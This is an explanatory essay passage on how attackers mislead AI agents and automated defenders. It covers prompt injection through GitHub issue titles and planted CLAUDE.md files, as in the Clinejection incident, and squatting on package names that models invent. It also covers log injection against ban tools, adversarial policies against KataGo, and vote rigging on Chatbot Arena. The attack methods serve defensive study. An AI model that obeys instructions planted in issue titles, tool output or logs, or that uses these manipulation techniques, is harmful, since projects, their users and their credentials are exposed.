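A language model can make the same mistake as the shell, and the attacker doesn't need special characters to cause it. Khan's *Clinejection* describes an example involving Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of users. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to sort new GitHub *issues* (bug reports and requests). The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

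Cline's workflow pasted the issue's title into the middle of the agent's instructions, using the same kind of placeholder as Ultralytics. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and said the agent had to install a helper tool before continuing. Claude installed the tool in every attempt on a copy of the repository, and the installation ran a script that Claude could not inspect first. As with the false diagnoses in server logs, the title presented the attacker's command as a step in the agent's job.

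From there, an attacker could tamper with the project's cache and wait for the nightly release process to use it. That process held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no answer, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using the cache in its release process and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, somebody used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours.

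Khan considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says that the attacker found Khan's test attack in public before he announced it, and then used it against the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also lists prompt injection as the reported route.

Other agents had a weakness similar to Cline's. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that in April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. A crafted pull-request title made Anthropic's code-review tool run commands and reveal credentials, according to Digital Today. Google's tool published its own access key after reading a crafted issue title and some follow-up text. Google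 paid a $1,337 reward for the report, according to ThreatCluster.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such designs are. The researchers built a program that traces outside text into a model and the model's answer into later commands, then ran it on 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI. After checking the results by hand, they counted 496 exploitable workflows, 343 of them previously unknown. Issue titles and descriptions, which the study counts together, were a source in 86.5% of cases, and branch names and commit data in 3.6%. The count measures where a stranger's text can reach something harmful, not how often a given model would obey it.

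In 419 of the 496 cases, a later script acted on the model's answer. For example, a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository asked the model to choose labels for each new issue, and a script then applied whatever labels the model returned. Removing the model's tools would not protect a workflow like this, because the script would still act on the model's answer.

A filename can also give an attacker influence without containing any message. Coding agents look for their project's instructions in files with fixed names, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran real GitHub workflows in which a stranger's pull request included such a file. The workflow fetched the proposed changes, and because of the file's name, the agent loaded it as its operator's instructions before beginning the review. At least one serious attack worked against each of the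 four AI providers tested. They consider this route the most consequential, and note that leading models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description.

A project could load these files only from its main branch, which outsiders can't change. It could also require a person to approve each run, but then outsiders' contributions get no automatic review until somebody looks at them, and the approval doesn't make the files any safer.

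### Package names that the model invents

In all these cases, the agent read a name the attacker chose, but with invented package names, the model supplies the name itself. Suppose the web shop's agent needs code to check postal addresses, and it writes a command to install a package with a sensible name that the model made up. If an attacker has already registered that name, the agent installs the attacker's code, even though nothing it read came from the attacker.

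*PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can put many questions to popular models, collect the package names that the models often invent, and register them. The best-known study of the problem is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). It covered 16 models and over a million package recommendations, drawn from about 40,000 programming questions, according to *PackMonitor*. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that invented names were common and that the rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

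A newer test, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), measured how often eight models invent package names. Of about 80,000 Python package names that the models produced by default, 24.7% were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted as invented the modules that come with Python and so don't appear in the registry, so rates from different studies need careful comparison. The average is a poor guide to the strongest current models, because some of the models tested were very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half its names across the whole test. The average also doesn't measure how often the same invented name recurs, and an attacker who registers a name benefits only if it comes up again.

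Some languages don't need a central package registry. Go programs often refer to packages by their web address, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses generated by the models it tested did not exist. To exploit one of these addresses, an attacker would need to create the matching GitHub account or project, if the name was still free.

### What the remedies cost

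*Escaping* means marking a name so that the program reading it treats it as plain data. It loses no information, and it works well for shells because they follow exact rules about where a quoted name ends. Ultralytics could have stored the branch name in a variable and quoted it, so that the shell handled it as a name. Banning suspicious characters is less reliable. In *Usernames*, geofft (2024), a reader of the news site LWN, pointed out that the Ultralytics branch name contained only ordinary printable characters and no spaces. A rule that allowed only letters, digits and hyphens would have stopped that name, but it would not stop an English sentence asking an agent to install something.

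Language models have no exact rule for where a quotation ends, so quotation marks around a title are just more text to interpret. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend shortening outside text, escaping it, marking where it begins and ends, and telling the model to treat it as data, but they did not build this part of their system and have no results for it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on logs, tags and a warning helped only modestly.

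Replacing names with neutral identifiers gives stronger protection, because the attacker's words never reach the model. But an agent given "Issue 4521" instead of "Login page crashes in Safari" can't label the issue or notice that it is a duplicate. A backup agent could work with "file 7", and ordinary software could look up the real filename when it needed to copy the file. Replacing filenames is harder in source code, where files refer to one another by name. The software would have to replace every reference consistently, and a coding agent would still lose the hints that good names give about what each file does.

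As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest putting only the issue number in the agent's instructions and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the title out of the developer's instructions, but the agent still reads it as tool output. The attacks through logs also worked through tool output, so the change probably helps less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking the model's answer against a fixed set of labels. An attacker could then still get an issue mislabelled, but could not insert a command into the script that applies the label.

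An *approved list* of names suits packages best, because an organisation can decide in advance which ones it trusts. No one can write a list of acceptable bug-report titles, since a useful report usually describes something new. Checking that a package exists is not enough, because a registry search would accept an invented name as soon as an attacker registered it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) still counts such a name as invented if it was registered after the model's training data ended. In the eight-model test, giving models relevant reference material reduced the share of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%, which is still far too high for this method to replace a list.

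An agent limited to a list of approved packages can't use a good new or obscure package until somebody reviews it. A reviewer in a hurry may rely on download counts, which an attacker can inflate. An approved package can also become malicious later. Ultralytics would have been on many companies' lists, and the malicious version 8.3.41 was published under its real name. PyPI advises developers to specify the exact version of each package and check the file against a known fingerprint. A company that had done this with an earlier version of Ultralytics would not have installed the malicious one, though it would also have to approve every security update by hand.

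## Events an attacker triggers, times or prevents

A filename or a log field can contain words that an attacker chose. An attacker can also mislead an agent without supplying any words, by causing a real event, choosing when it happens or keeping it from being recorded.

### Making a server ban the wrong person

Attackers constantly try to guess passwords on internet servers, so many administrators run a program that reads the login records and bans any network address with too many failed logins. *Log injection* (Daniel Cid, 2007) showed that outsiders could make three of these programs, DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban, ban an address that had done nothing.

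In the DenyHosts attack, the attacker connected to the login service and, instead of a protocol version, sent a sentence that looked like the record of a refused login from somebody else's address. The server accurately logged this as an invalid version from the attacker's own address. But DenyHosts looked for the wording of a refused login anywhere in the line, so it took the address from the attacker's sentence and banned it after five repeats. If the attacker put "all" in place of an address, DenyHosts locked everyone out. Tavis Ormandy replied on the Full Disclosure mailing list that he had discussed several such attacks a year earlier and had warned the programs' developers that there were undoubtedly more.

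These attacks still needed attacker-written text, and Cid's repair was to make DenyHosts match the whole line more strictly. But a program that reads every line correctly will still ban the wrong person if that person's address really appears in the log. An attacker can arrange this by failing logins from an address that the victim shares, as with the mobile network in the web shop example. An attacker can also set up a web page that makes visitors' browsers send bad requests to the server, which then records the visitors' addresses. If the program also bans addresses for scanning the server, the attacker can send packets with the victim's address forged as the return address. This doesn't work for most logins, because the attacker would never receive the server's replies. Some services lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that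 customer out.

AI agents now make similar decisions. The defending agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which tests AI attackers and defenders on practice networks, watches for signs of intrusion such as failed logins. A language model then picks a response, which may be to add a firewall rule, replace passwords or cut a machine off from the network. This could work better than a fixed rule because the agent has full documentation of the network, so it might notice that an address it is about to block belongs to one of the network's own machines. But it has no comparable list of innocent customers, so it might not notice when it is about to block one of them.

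In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a more restricted agent and considered an attacker who tries to turn it against its owner's systems. The agent reads security alerts and chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and ordinary software writes the command. Before the agent sees a record, a filter checks it for planted instructions. The filter caught 94.5% of 200 attack texts, compared with 25% for the same model without the filter, and wrongly stopped one of 1,000 harmless records.

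Koutidis and colleagues instructed the filter to stop records that contain orders and forward records that describe a security event, giving a failed password as an example. A properly working filter therefore forwards a failed login that an attacker has staged. The software then checks the agent's choice. For a block, it tests whether the target is a correctly formatted network address, and the victim's address passes. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of action and target is still open to attack.

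### Floods and well-timed failures

An attacker who can set off one alert can usually set off thousands, either to hide a real intrusion or to exhaust whoever has to read them. People did this to intrusion detectors long before AI agents existed. In 2001, a program called Stick generated traffic to match the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, so each alert was correct that the traffic matched a rule.

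An AI agent can read more alerts than a person, but each one takes time. The filter that Koutidis and colleagues added raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class computer, because most requests now needed three calls to a language model instead of one. At that speed, processing 2,000 staged alerts one at a time would take almost eight hours. Their system groups related alerts into incidents, so the real delay would probably be shorter. It also limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and how soon it can repeat an action against the same target. These limits stop a flood of alerts from causing many hasty bans at once, but they could also delay the response to a real intrusion while the system handles the staged alerts.

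Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, flooded a prototype network monitor that uses a language model by replaying recorded traffic. The flood delayed the monitor's updates and increased its computing load. The test did not show that this would cause the monitor to miss an intrusion.

Fewer events can be enough if the attacker times them well. AIOpsDoom, for example, let the attacker decide when the repair agent started work. Timing can also mislead an agent about causes. If the web shop's errors start just after a change to a payment setting, the agent may wrongly blame that change.

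A careful engineer would guard against that kind of coincidence by giving the new setting to 5% of visitors and comparing their error rate with everyone else's. Ordinary attacks would affect both groups about equally. But if the attacker can tell from the checkout page which setting is in use, they can cause errors only under the new one. The comparison would then support the wrong explanation, even though the error counts were accurate and the method was sound. If the new setting included a security fix, the agent would remove that fix.

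### Steering a defender that learns

Some defence systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn rewards. An attacker who stages an event can therefore affect what such a system learns as well as what it does next.

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, trained a defender on a simulated network of ten machines. The defender saw counts of events on each machine, such as file transfers and failed requests. It could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network containing only fake files. With one learning algorithm and suitable settings, the defender learned to trap the intruder in the decoy. The researchers then let the intruder distort the counts by also doing things normal users do, such as sending files between machines. With the same algorithm and settings,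 the defender failed to learn a useful strategy, and the intruder stole the real files most of the time. The result comes from one small network, and some other settings produced a bad defender even without the deception.

They describe the intruder's problem in two steps. Let ô be a set of counts that the defender might see, and let π(a | ô) be the probability that the defender takes action a after seeing them. The intruder first looks for the ô that maximises

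E[Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ],

where r̂ₜ is the intruder's reward at time t, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over the actions the defender would choose. The intruder then works backwards to find the actions on the network that would most probably produce ô. The second step is necessary because the intruder cannot type ô into the defender's input. Some sets of counts may be impossible to produce, or may require actions that give the intruder away.

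Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than earlier work in which attackers directly edited what the defender saw, because encryption and similar measures can protect records from editing. Their intruder still has a lot of access, since it controls several machines inside the network and can replace programs on them so that a normal user's file transfer fails.

Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025), in *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, assume an even stronger attacker, who has already compromised part of a defence agent, and formally analyse how that attacker can steer the rest of it. Pasquini and colleagues describe this attacker as privileged and able to change or create logs and alerts at will. The analysis is meant to help defenders find the components that would give an attacker the greatest advantage and harden those first.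 It is useful for limiting the damage from a break-in, but is little help in judging how far an outsider with only partial control could steer the same agent.

### An opponent that wins by falling over

Games provide cleaner evidence because the rules define exactly what the attacker can do. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used games between simulated humanoid robots, including one in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner observes its own body and the position of the blocker's joints. Other researchers had trained both robots by having them play each other for at least 680 million time steps.

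Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker whose only goal was to beat it. Training took 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. The new blocker never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

To test whether the blocker's position was responsible, the researchers fixed the runner's view of the blocker at a typical starting position. The runner could no longer see what its opponent was doing, and it won 99% of games against the contorted blocker but lost 78% against the normal blocker, which it needed to see. An agent that ignores everything an attacker can influence may similarly do worse when no one is attacking it.

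Strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. This is a problem for a defence that only looks for unusual inputs. The contorted blocker produced very unusual activity inside the runner's neural network, but the harmless random one produced activity almost as unusual. In a sumo game, some normal opponents produced activity as unusual as the random one did, so an alarm based on this measure would also flag honest players.

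The attack worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In the sumo game, a robot loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of collapsing. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse than normal opponents against the other two. It also did much worse when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies, whose positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. That fits the idea that controlling fewer features gives an attacker less power, although a four-legged robot may also be harder to knock over.

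Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained another attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first, by lying on the ground and physically tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because the attacker could no longer win by confusion alone. But retraining also made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 48% to 57% even when the retraining included games against it.

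### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger player might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid or passing, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself.

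The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over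 an hour per move on an expensive home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, he then used the strategy to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

Every position in these games was legal, and KataGo's input showed every stone correctly. The attacker could only place a stone or pass on its turn. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers added two stones to the board to confuse KataGo. An attacker who could do that would have easier ways to win. Their own attacker could query KataGo's neural network to learn what it would do in any position. Someone attacking an AI agent may have a similar advantage if they can run the same model privately and rehearse against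 it.

A content filter would find nothing illegal to remove from the board. To be useful, it would have to recognise when a ring of stones is in danger, which KataGo itself does badly.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 steps of search, using a slightly different ring.

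Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether the original design caused the blind spot. The table shows the results for attackers trained or retrained against each version.

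| Version of the Go program | Steps of search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| With the rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
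| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search generally makes the program harder to beat, so rows with different amounts of search are not directly comparable. Every attack from the table's second row down used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick against the December 2023 version. KataGo gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The trick won 91% of games at 512 steps but worked less well with more search.

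The defences did help. After the nine rounds, the program beat every attacker from those rounds, and a newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training defenders against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But their results so far favour the attacker, who needs only one variation that the defender has not learned.

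*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose experiments include the video game StarCraft II, describes a similar pattern. The attacker controls neutral agents. Retraining the victims to cope with a known number of attacking agents protected them, but the protection collapsed when the attackers also retrained and their number changed.

None of this proves that language-model agents have blind spots as severe as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be an easy setting for building a robust system, since there are few legal moves and the program is far better than any human. An operations agent has neither advantage, and outsiders can affect a web shop in many more ways than they can affect a Go board.

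### Keeping an event out of the record

An attacker can also gain by preventing an alert. DenyHosts banned an address after five failed logins by default, so a password guesser could try four times and move to another address. If a program bans an address after k failures and never resets the count, an attacker with N addresses can make N(k − 1) guesses without a ban. With 10,000 addresses and a limit of five, that is 40,000 guesses. The server records every guess, but a program that counts failures by address raises no alert. Lowering the limit to two would reduce the total to 10,000 guesses, but it would also ban customers who mistype a password twice and make it easier to get an innocent user's address banned.

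An attacker can also avoid an alert by doing harm with ordinary tools. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an intruder who has broken into some machines and moves between them with the administrators' own programs and passwords, to leave as little as possible for detectors to flag. These actions are logged correctly, but the logs look like records of routine maintenance.

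The intruder may also stop a record from reaching the defender. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) tested this on a defender that was still learning to protect an important server. At each training step, the strongest attacker made two machines falsely appear compromised and hid the signs of compromise on two others. This attacker took control of the server in almost every experiment. When the defender looked for readings that the attacker had probably changed and reversed them, the attacker's success rate fell to less than 30% on average. The defender had to guess how many readings were false, and the average includes guesses that were too low or too high.

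This attacker altered the readings directly, which takes more power than shaping events from outside. The experiment also combined hidden compromises with false ones, so it doesn't show how much damage the hiding alone did. Still, the false readings mattered more on some machines than others, so an attacker with limited control could do better by choosing which signs to hide.

If an attacker suppresses evidence, a content filter has nothing to inspect. A defender can sometimes notice a missing record, for example when a backup program normally reports every night. But a missing report could mean that an attacker disabled the program, that it crashed or that someone unplugged a cable. An attacker can also block the report on purpose to make the agent overreact. Most intrusions have no schedule to compare with, and an agent that finds no failed logins can't tell from the log alone whether nobody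 tried to break in or somebody already had a password.

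## Ratings, prices and popularity counts moved by an attacker

Agents often use counts and averages to choose between alternatives. A shopping agent may compare products by star rating, and a coding agent may choose between two libraries by number of downloads. Software that selects a language model to answer a question can consult a public ranking of models. These numbers are useful because they summarize the experience of thousands of people. An agent can also make a choice because of one number alone, as happened with the false 4.9 rating in the restaurant test by Kariyappa and colleagues.

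An attacker can move a rating, price or popularity count without falsifying anything. Suppose a supplier to a web shop asks only its happiest customers to leave a rating. Each rating is honest and the shop averages them correctly, but the average reflects only the opinions of the customers the supplier picked.

### What it costs to move a number

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game, using school admissions as an example. The number of books in a family's home predicts a child's success at school quite well, so a school might use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many they never read. The school's count would still be accurate, but it would predict very little about the child's success.

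In the game, one side publishes a rule f, which gives the value 1 to anyone it accepts and −1 to anyone it rejects. The other side has features x, such as 45 books, and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). It chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so someone whom the rule would reject changes their features only if they can qualify at a cost below 2.

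The same calculation can be done in money. Suppose a coding agent installs only libraries with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to show appreciation or to bookmark it. If a fake star costs ten cents (an invented price), buying 1,000 for a new library costs $100, and an attacker who expects to steal more than that will pay. To deter an attacker who expects to steal $10,000, the agent would have to require over 100,000 stars, which would rule out nearly every honest library. The reliability of a metric therefore depends roughly on how much it costs to move compared with what an attacker could gain by moving it. A star count may be reliable enough for choosing a tutorial but not for choosing the code that handles payments.

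Hardt and colleagues show that for some kinds of cost, whoever sets the rule can anticipate the gaming and do nearly as well as possible. Suppose a school wants families with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.1 on a scale where acceptance is worth 2. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, so the school requires 70. A family with 45 books would have to spend 2.5, so it gives up, while a family with 55 spends 1.5 and qualifies. The school still gets the families it wanted, but some of them had to buy books just to qualify.

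Raising the threshold works only if deserving candidates game the rule too. Most good developers presumably don't buy stars, so a coding agent that required more stars would exclude their libraries and keep the ones whose owners had bought them.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with less convenient costs, no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result, showing that under a similar assumption no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, roughly a rule that small changes would not improve.

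The classifier that Hardt and colleagues designed beat a standard one on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers misjudged how much spammers would lose by making each change. The researchers assumed that spammers would lose a lot by making changes that defeat their purpose, such as removing a link to malware. This suggests looking for features that attackers in particular would lose a lot by changing. Keeping the rule secret is less promising, because outsiders can often work it out from who gets accepted.

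### What a median can resist

Some summary statistics are harder for an attacker to move than others. Suppose the web shop's agent receives 100 page-load times, of which 99 are 100 milliseconds and one is 10,000. The mean is (99 × 100 + 10,000) / 100 = 199 milliseconds, so a single reading has almost doubled it. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is still 100 milliseconds.

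The *breakdown point* of a summary statistic is the smallest share of the readings that an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. A single reading is enough to do this to a mean, however many others there are, while a median takes half of the readings. If an attacker adds 100 readings of 10,000 milliseconds to 100 honest readings of 100 milliseconds, the two middle values are 100 and 10,000, so the median is their average, 5,050. One more false reading raises it to 10,000.

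An attacker with less than half the readings can still partly control the median. If a share ε of the readings are false and all very high, the median moves to percentile 50 / (1 − ε) of the honest readings. If a fifth of the readings are false, for example, it moves to percentile 62.5. The shift hardly matters when honest readings are close together, as loading times may be.

An agent that switches from means to medians for safety can make a product's rating much easier to attack when the individual ratings are far apart, as they often are. Suppose 55 customers give a product five stars and 45 give it one. Eleven fake one-star ratings lower the median from five to one, but they lower the mean only from 3.2 to about 3.0.

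A median can also hide a real problem. If one customer in a hundred really waits ten seconds for the page, the agent can see a hint of it in the mean but not in the median.

The median's breakdown point is one half, which means an attacker must supply about half the readings to control it. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to supply a reading. In a *Sybil attack*, one person poses as many participants. If a product has 5,000 honest ratings and each new account costs a dollar, taking over the median costs about $5,000. If accounts are free, it takes little more than the time to run a script.

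### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a public ranking of language models that has attracted millions of votes. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then finds the score ξ for each model that best fits all the votes, assuming that model A beats model B with probability

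e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB).

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, and the ranking lists the models by score.

Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't recognise a model by its answer. Researchers from Google, Stanford and other institutions tested this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They asked 22 models a large set of questions, collecting 50 answers to each question from each model. For each question, they trained a simple classifier that looked only at which words an answer contained. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers recognised the target model more than 95% of the time.

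The researchers then simulated an attacker on records of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker repeatedly requested comparisons, voted for the target model when the classifier recognised it, and otherwise abstained. Moving a model up or down by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Larger moves took more, and the attacker had to request far more comparisons than it voted on because the target seldom came up.

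| Change in the target model's rank | Rigged votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers also worked out what the attack would cost. If the attacker takes N actions and each account can take m of them before the site blocks it, the total is

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of the classifier).

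With no defences, the attacker needs only one account, pays almost nothing per action, and spends about $440 on the classifier. The site can raise the cost of accounts and actions. Requiring a login makes each extra account expensive for an attacker but is easy for most honest voters, who already have an email address. Rejecting repeated questions would force the attacker to train a new classifier, at about $2.20, for every comparison. The 45,000 comparisons needed to move a model from second to first would then cost about $99,000.

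Chatbot Arena already had protection against bots and filtered out answers that named the model, so manipulating its ranking would have cost more than $440. Its operators told the researchers that they knew of no attempt to do so.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting on other models too. An attacker who votes only on the target ignores about 99% of the comparisons the site offers. Votes in those comparisons can still help the target because the models' Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. If the target is in tenth place, a vote for a weak model over the ninth-place model lowers that rival's score and helps the target. In a simulation that assumed the attacker knew the models' names, 20,000 votes that used this method raised a model by about ten places, compared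 with about four for votes on the target alone. The target still rose by five or six places when it appeared in none of the attacker's comparisons.

In a more realistic simulation, Min and colleagues used a single classifier to identify all 25 models. It still worked well enough on questions it had not seen in training to raise the target model's rank. This weakens the case for rejecting repeated questions, because an attacker with such a classifier wouldn't have to pay $2.20 for each new question.

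Min and colleagues also tried several defences. One looked for accounts whose votes differed from those of ordinary users. An attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. Another defence discarded votes for any model whose past results gave it less than a 30% chance of winning, but the target still rose six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes when a weak model gives the better answer.

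Attackers can disguise themselves by copying the public ranking when they vote on models other than their target. To catch them, researchers at Google and Stanford suggested that the site publish a slightly wrong ranking and look for accounts whose votes match its mistakes. Larger mistakes catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of attack on about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Rigged votes again worked, often raising a model two or three places when the attacker controlled under 2% of the votes. The other two attacks need no dishonest votes.

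In the first, *strategic prompting*, the attacker asks every question in a language that the target model handles unusually well, then votes for whichever answer is better. To simulate this, the researchers added copies of real votes in the chosen language. Because the attacker's votes are sincere, a check for insincere votes could not catch this attack, but a site could give each language a fixed weight in the total.

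In the second, *strategic nomination*, the attacker enters additional models into the ranking. Suppose voters compare each pair of models 100 times, so the Bradley-Terry ranking follows the total number of wins. Model B beats model A by 55 to 45, so B ranks first. The attacker then enters model C, which loses to A by 90 to 10 and to B by 60 to 40. A now has 45 + 90 = 135 wins and B has 55 + 60 = 115, so A ranks first, although voters still prefer B to A. In the tests, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model usually raised the target by one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th.

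Each of the three attacks could raise some models by at least 15 places, and combining them raised one model by as many as 45. All these results come from simulations on past votes, and a real attacker would also have to get past the site's login and bot checks.

### Stars for sale on GitHub

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to inflate a project's GitHub star count. Merchants on a black market sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Developers join exchanges and star each other's projects. Some projects offer gifts to people who star them, so these stars come from real people with real accounts.

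StarScout, a tool built by He and colleagues, looks for two traces that sellers of fake stars find hard to avoid. Some accounts star a single project and do almost nothing else. Others belong to groups that star the same set of projects within a short time, because the seller has promised delivery by a certain date. StarScout counts a project only if at least 50 of its stars look fake, since an ordinary user may also sign up, star one project and lose interest.

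StarScout searched records of 326 million stars and flagged 6.0 million as suspected fakes, given between July 2019 and December 2024. It linked 18,617 projects to fake-star campaigns and found that this activity rose sharply in 2024. The flagged stars are less than 2% of the total, but an attacker only needs enough to make one project look popular.

StarScout flags suspected fakes, some of which may be real. When the researchers checked its output against a confirmed malware campaign, it had caught 81% of the campaign's projects and 76% of its accounts. GitHub projects and accounts that StarScout flagged were also far more likely than random ones to have been deleted since.

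Most of the fake stars promoted malware that was online only briefly. One project looked like a blockchain application but stole its users' cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. Other buyers seem to have wanted publicity, but their stars attracted real attention for less than two months and afterwards did more harm than good. This somewhat reduces the risk to an agent choosing between established libraries, but two months is long enough for malware to steal from its users.

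Fake accounts also star popular, honest projects to make their own activity look normal. An agent that rejected every project with suspicious stars would reject some good ones, and an attacker could get a competitor's project rejected by buying stars for it. It would be safer for the agent to subtract the suspicious stars and judge the project on what remains.

Download counts are probably even easier to inflate than star counts, at least where a registry counts every download, because anyone can write a script that fetches the same package repeatedly. The same attacker could buy stars and run the script, which makes agreement between the two counts much less reliable as evidence of popularity.

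The studies of Chatbot Arena and GitHub measured ratings and popularity counts, but did not test how often an AI agent picks something because of them. A coding agent that reads a library's source code before installing it may be much less exposed to manipulated counts than one that installs the most popular search result.

### Success rates that favour a malicious library

An agent can also keep its own statistics on which tools work. In the scenario from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* mentioned earlier, the adversary also forges success reports for a malicious library, and the coding agent then recommends that library to later users. The paper proposes this attack but reports no experiment.

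The attacker might not have to forge the success reports. A library can do its advertised job while also copying passwords. If the attacker publishes such a library and runs it on easy tasks, every report of success is true. The statistic measures only whether the task finished, so it can't show that the library is safe.

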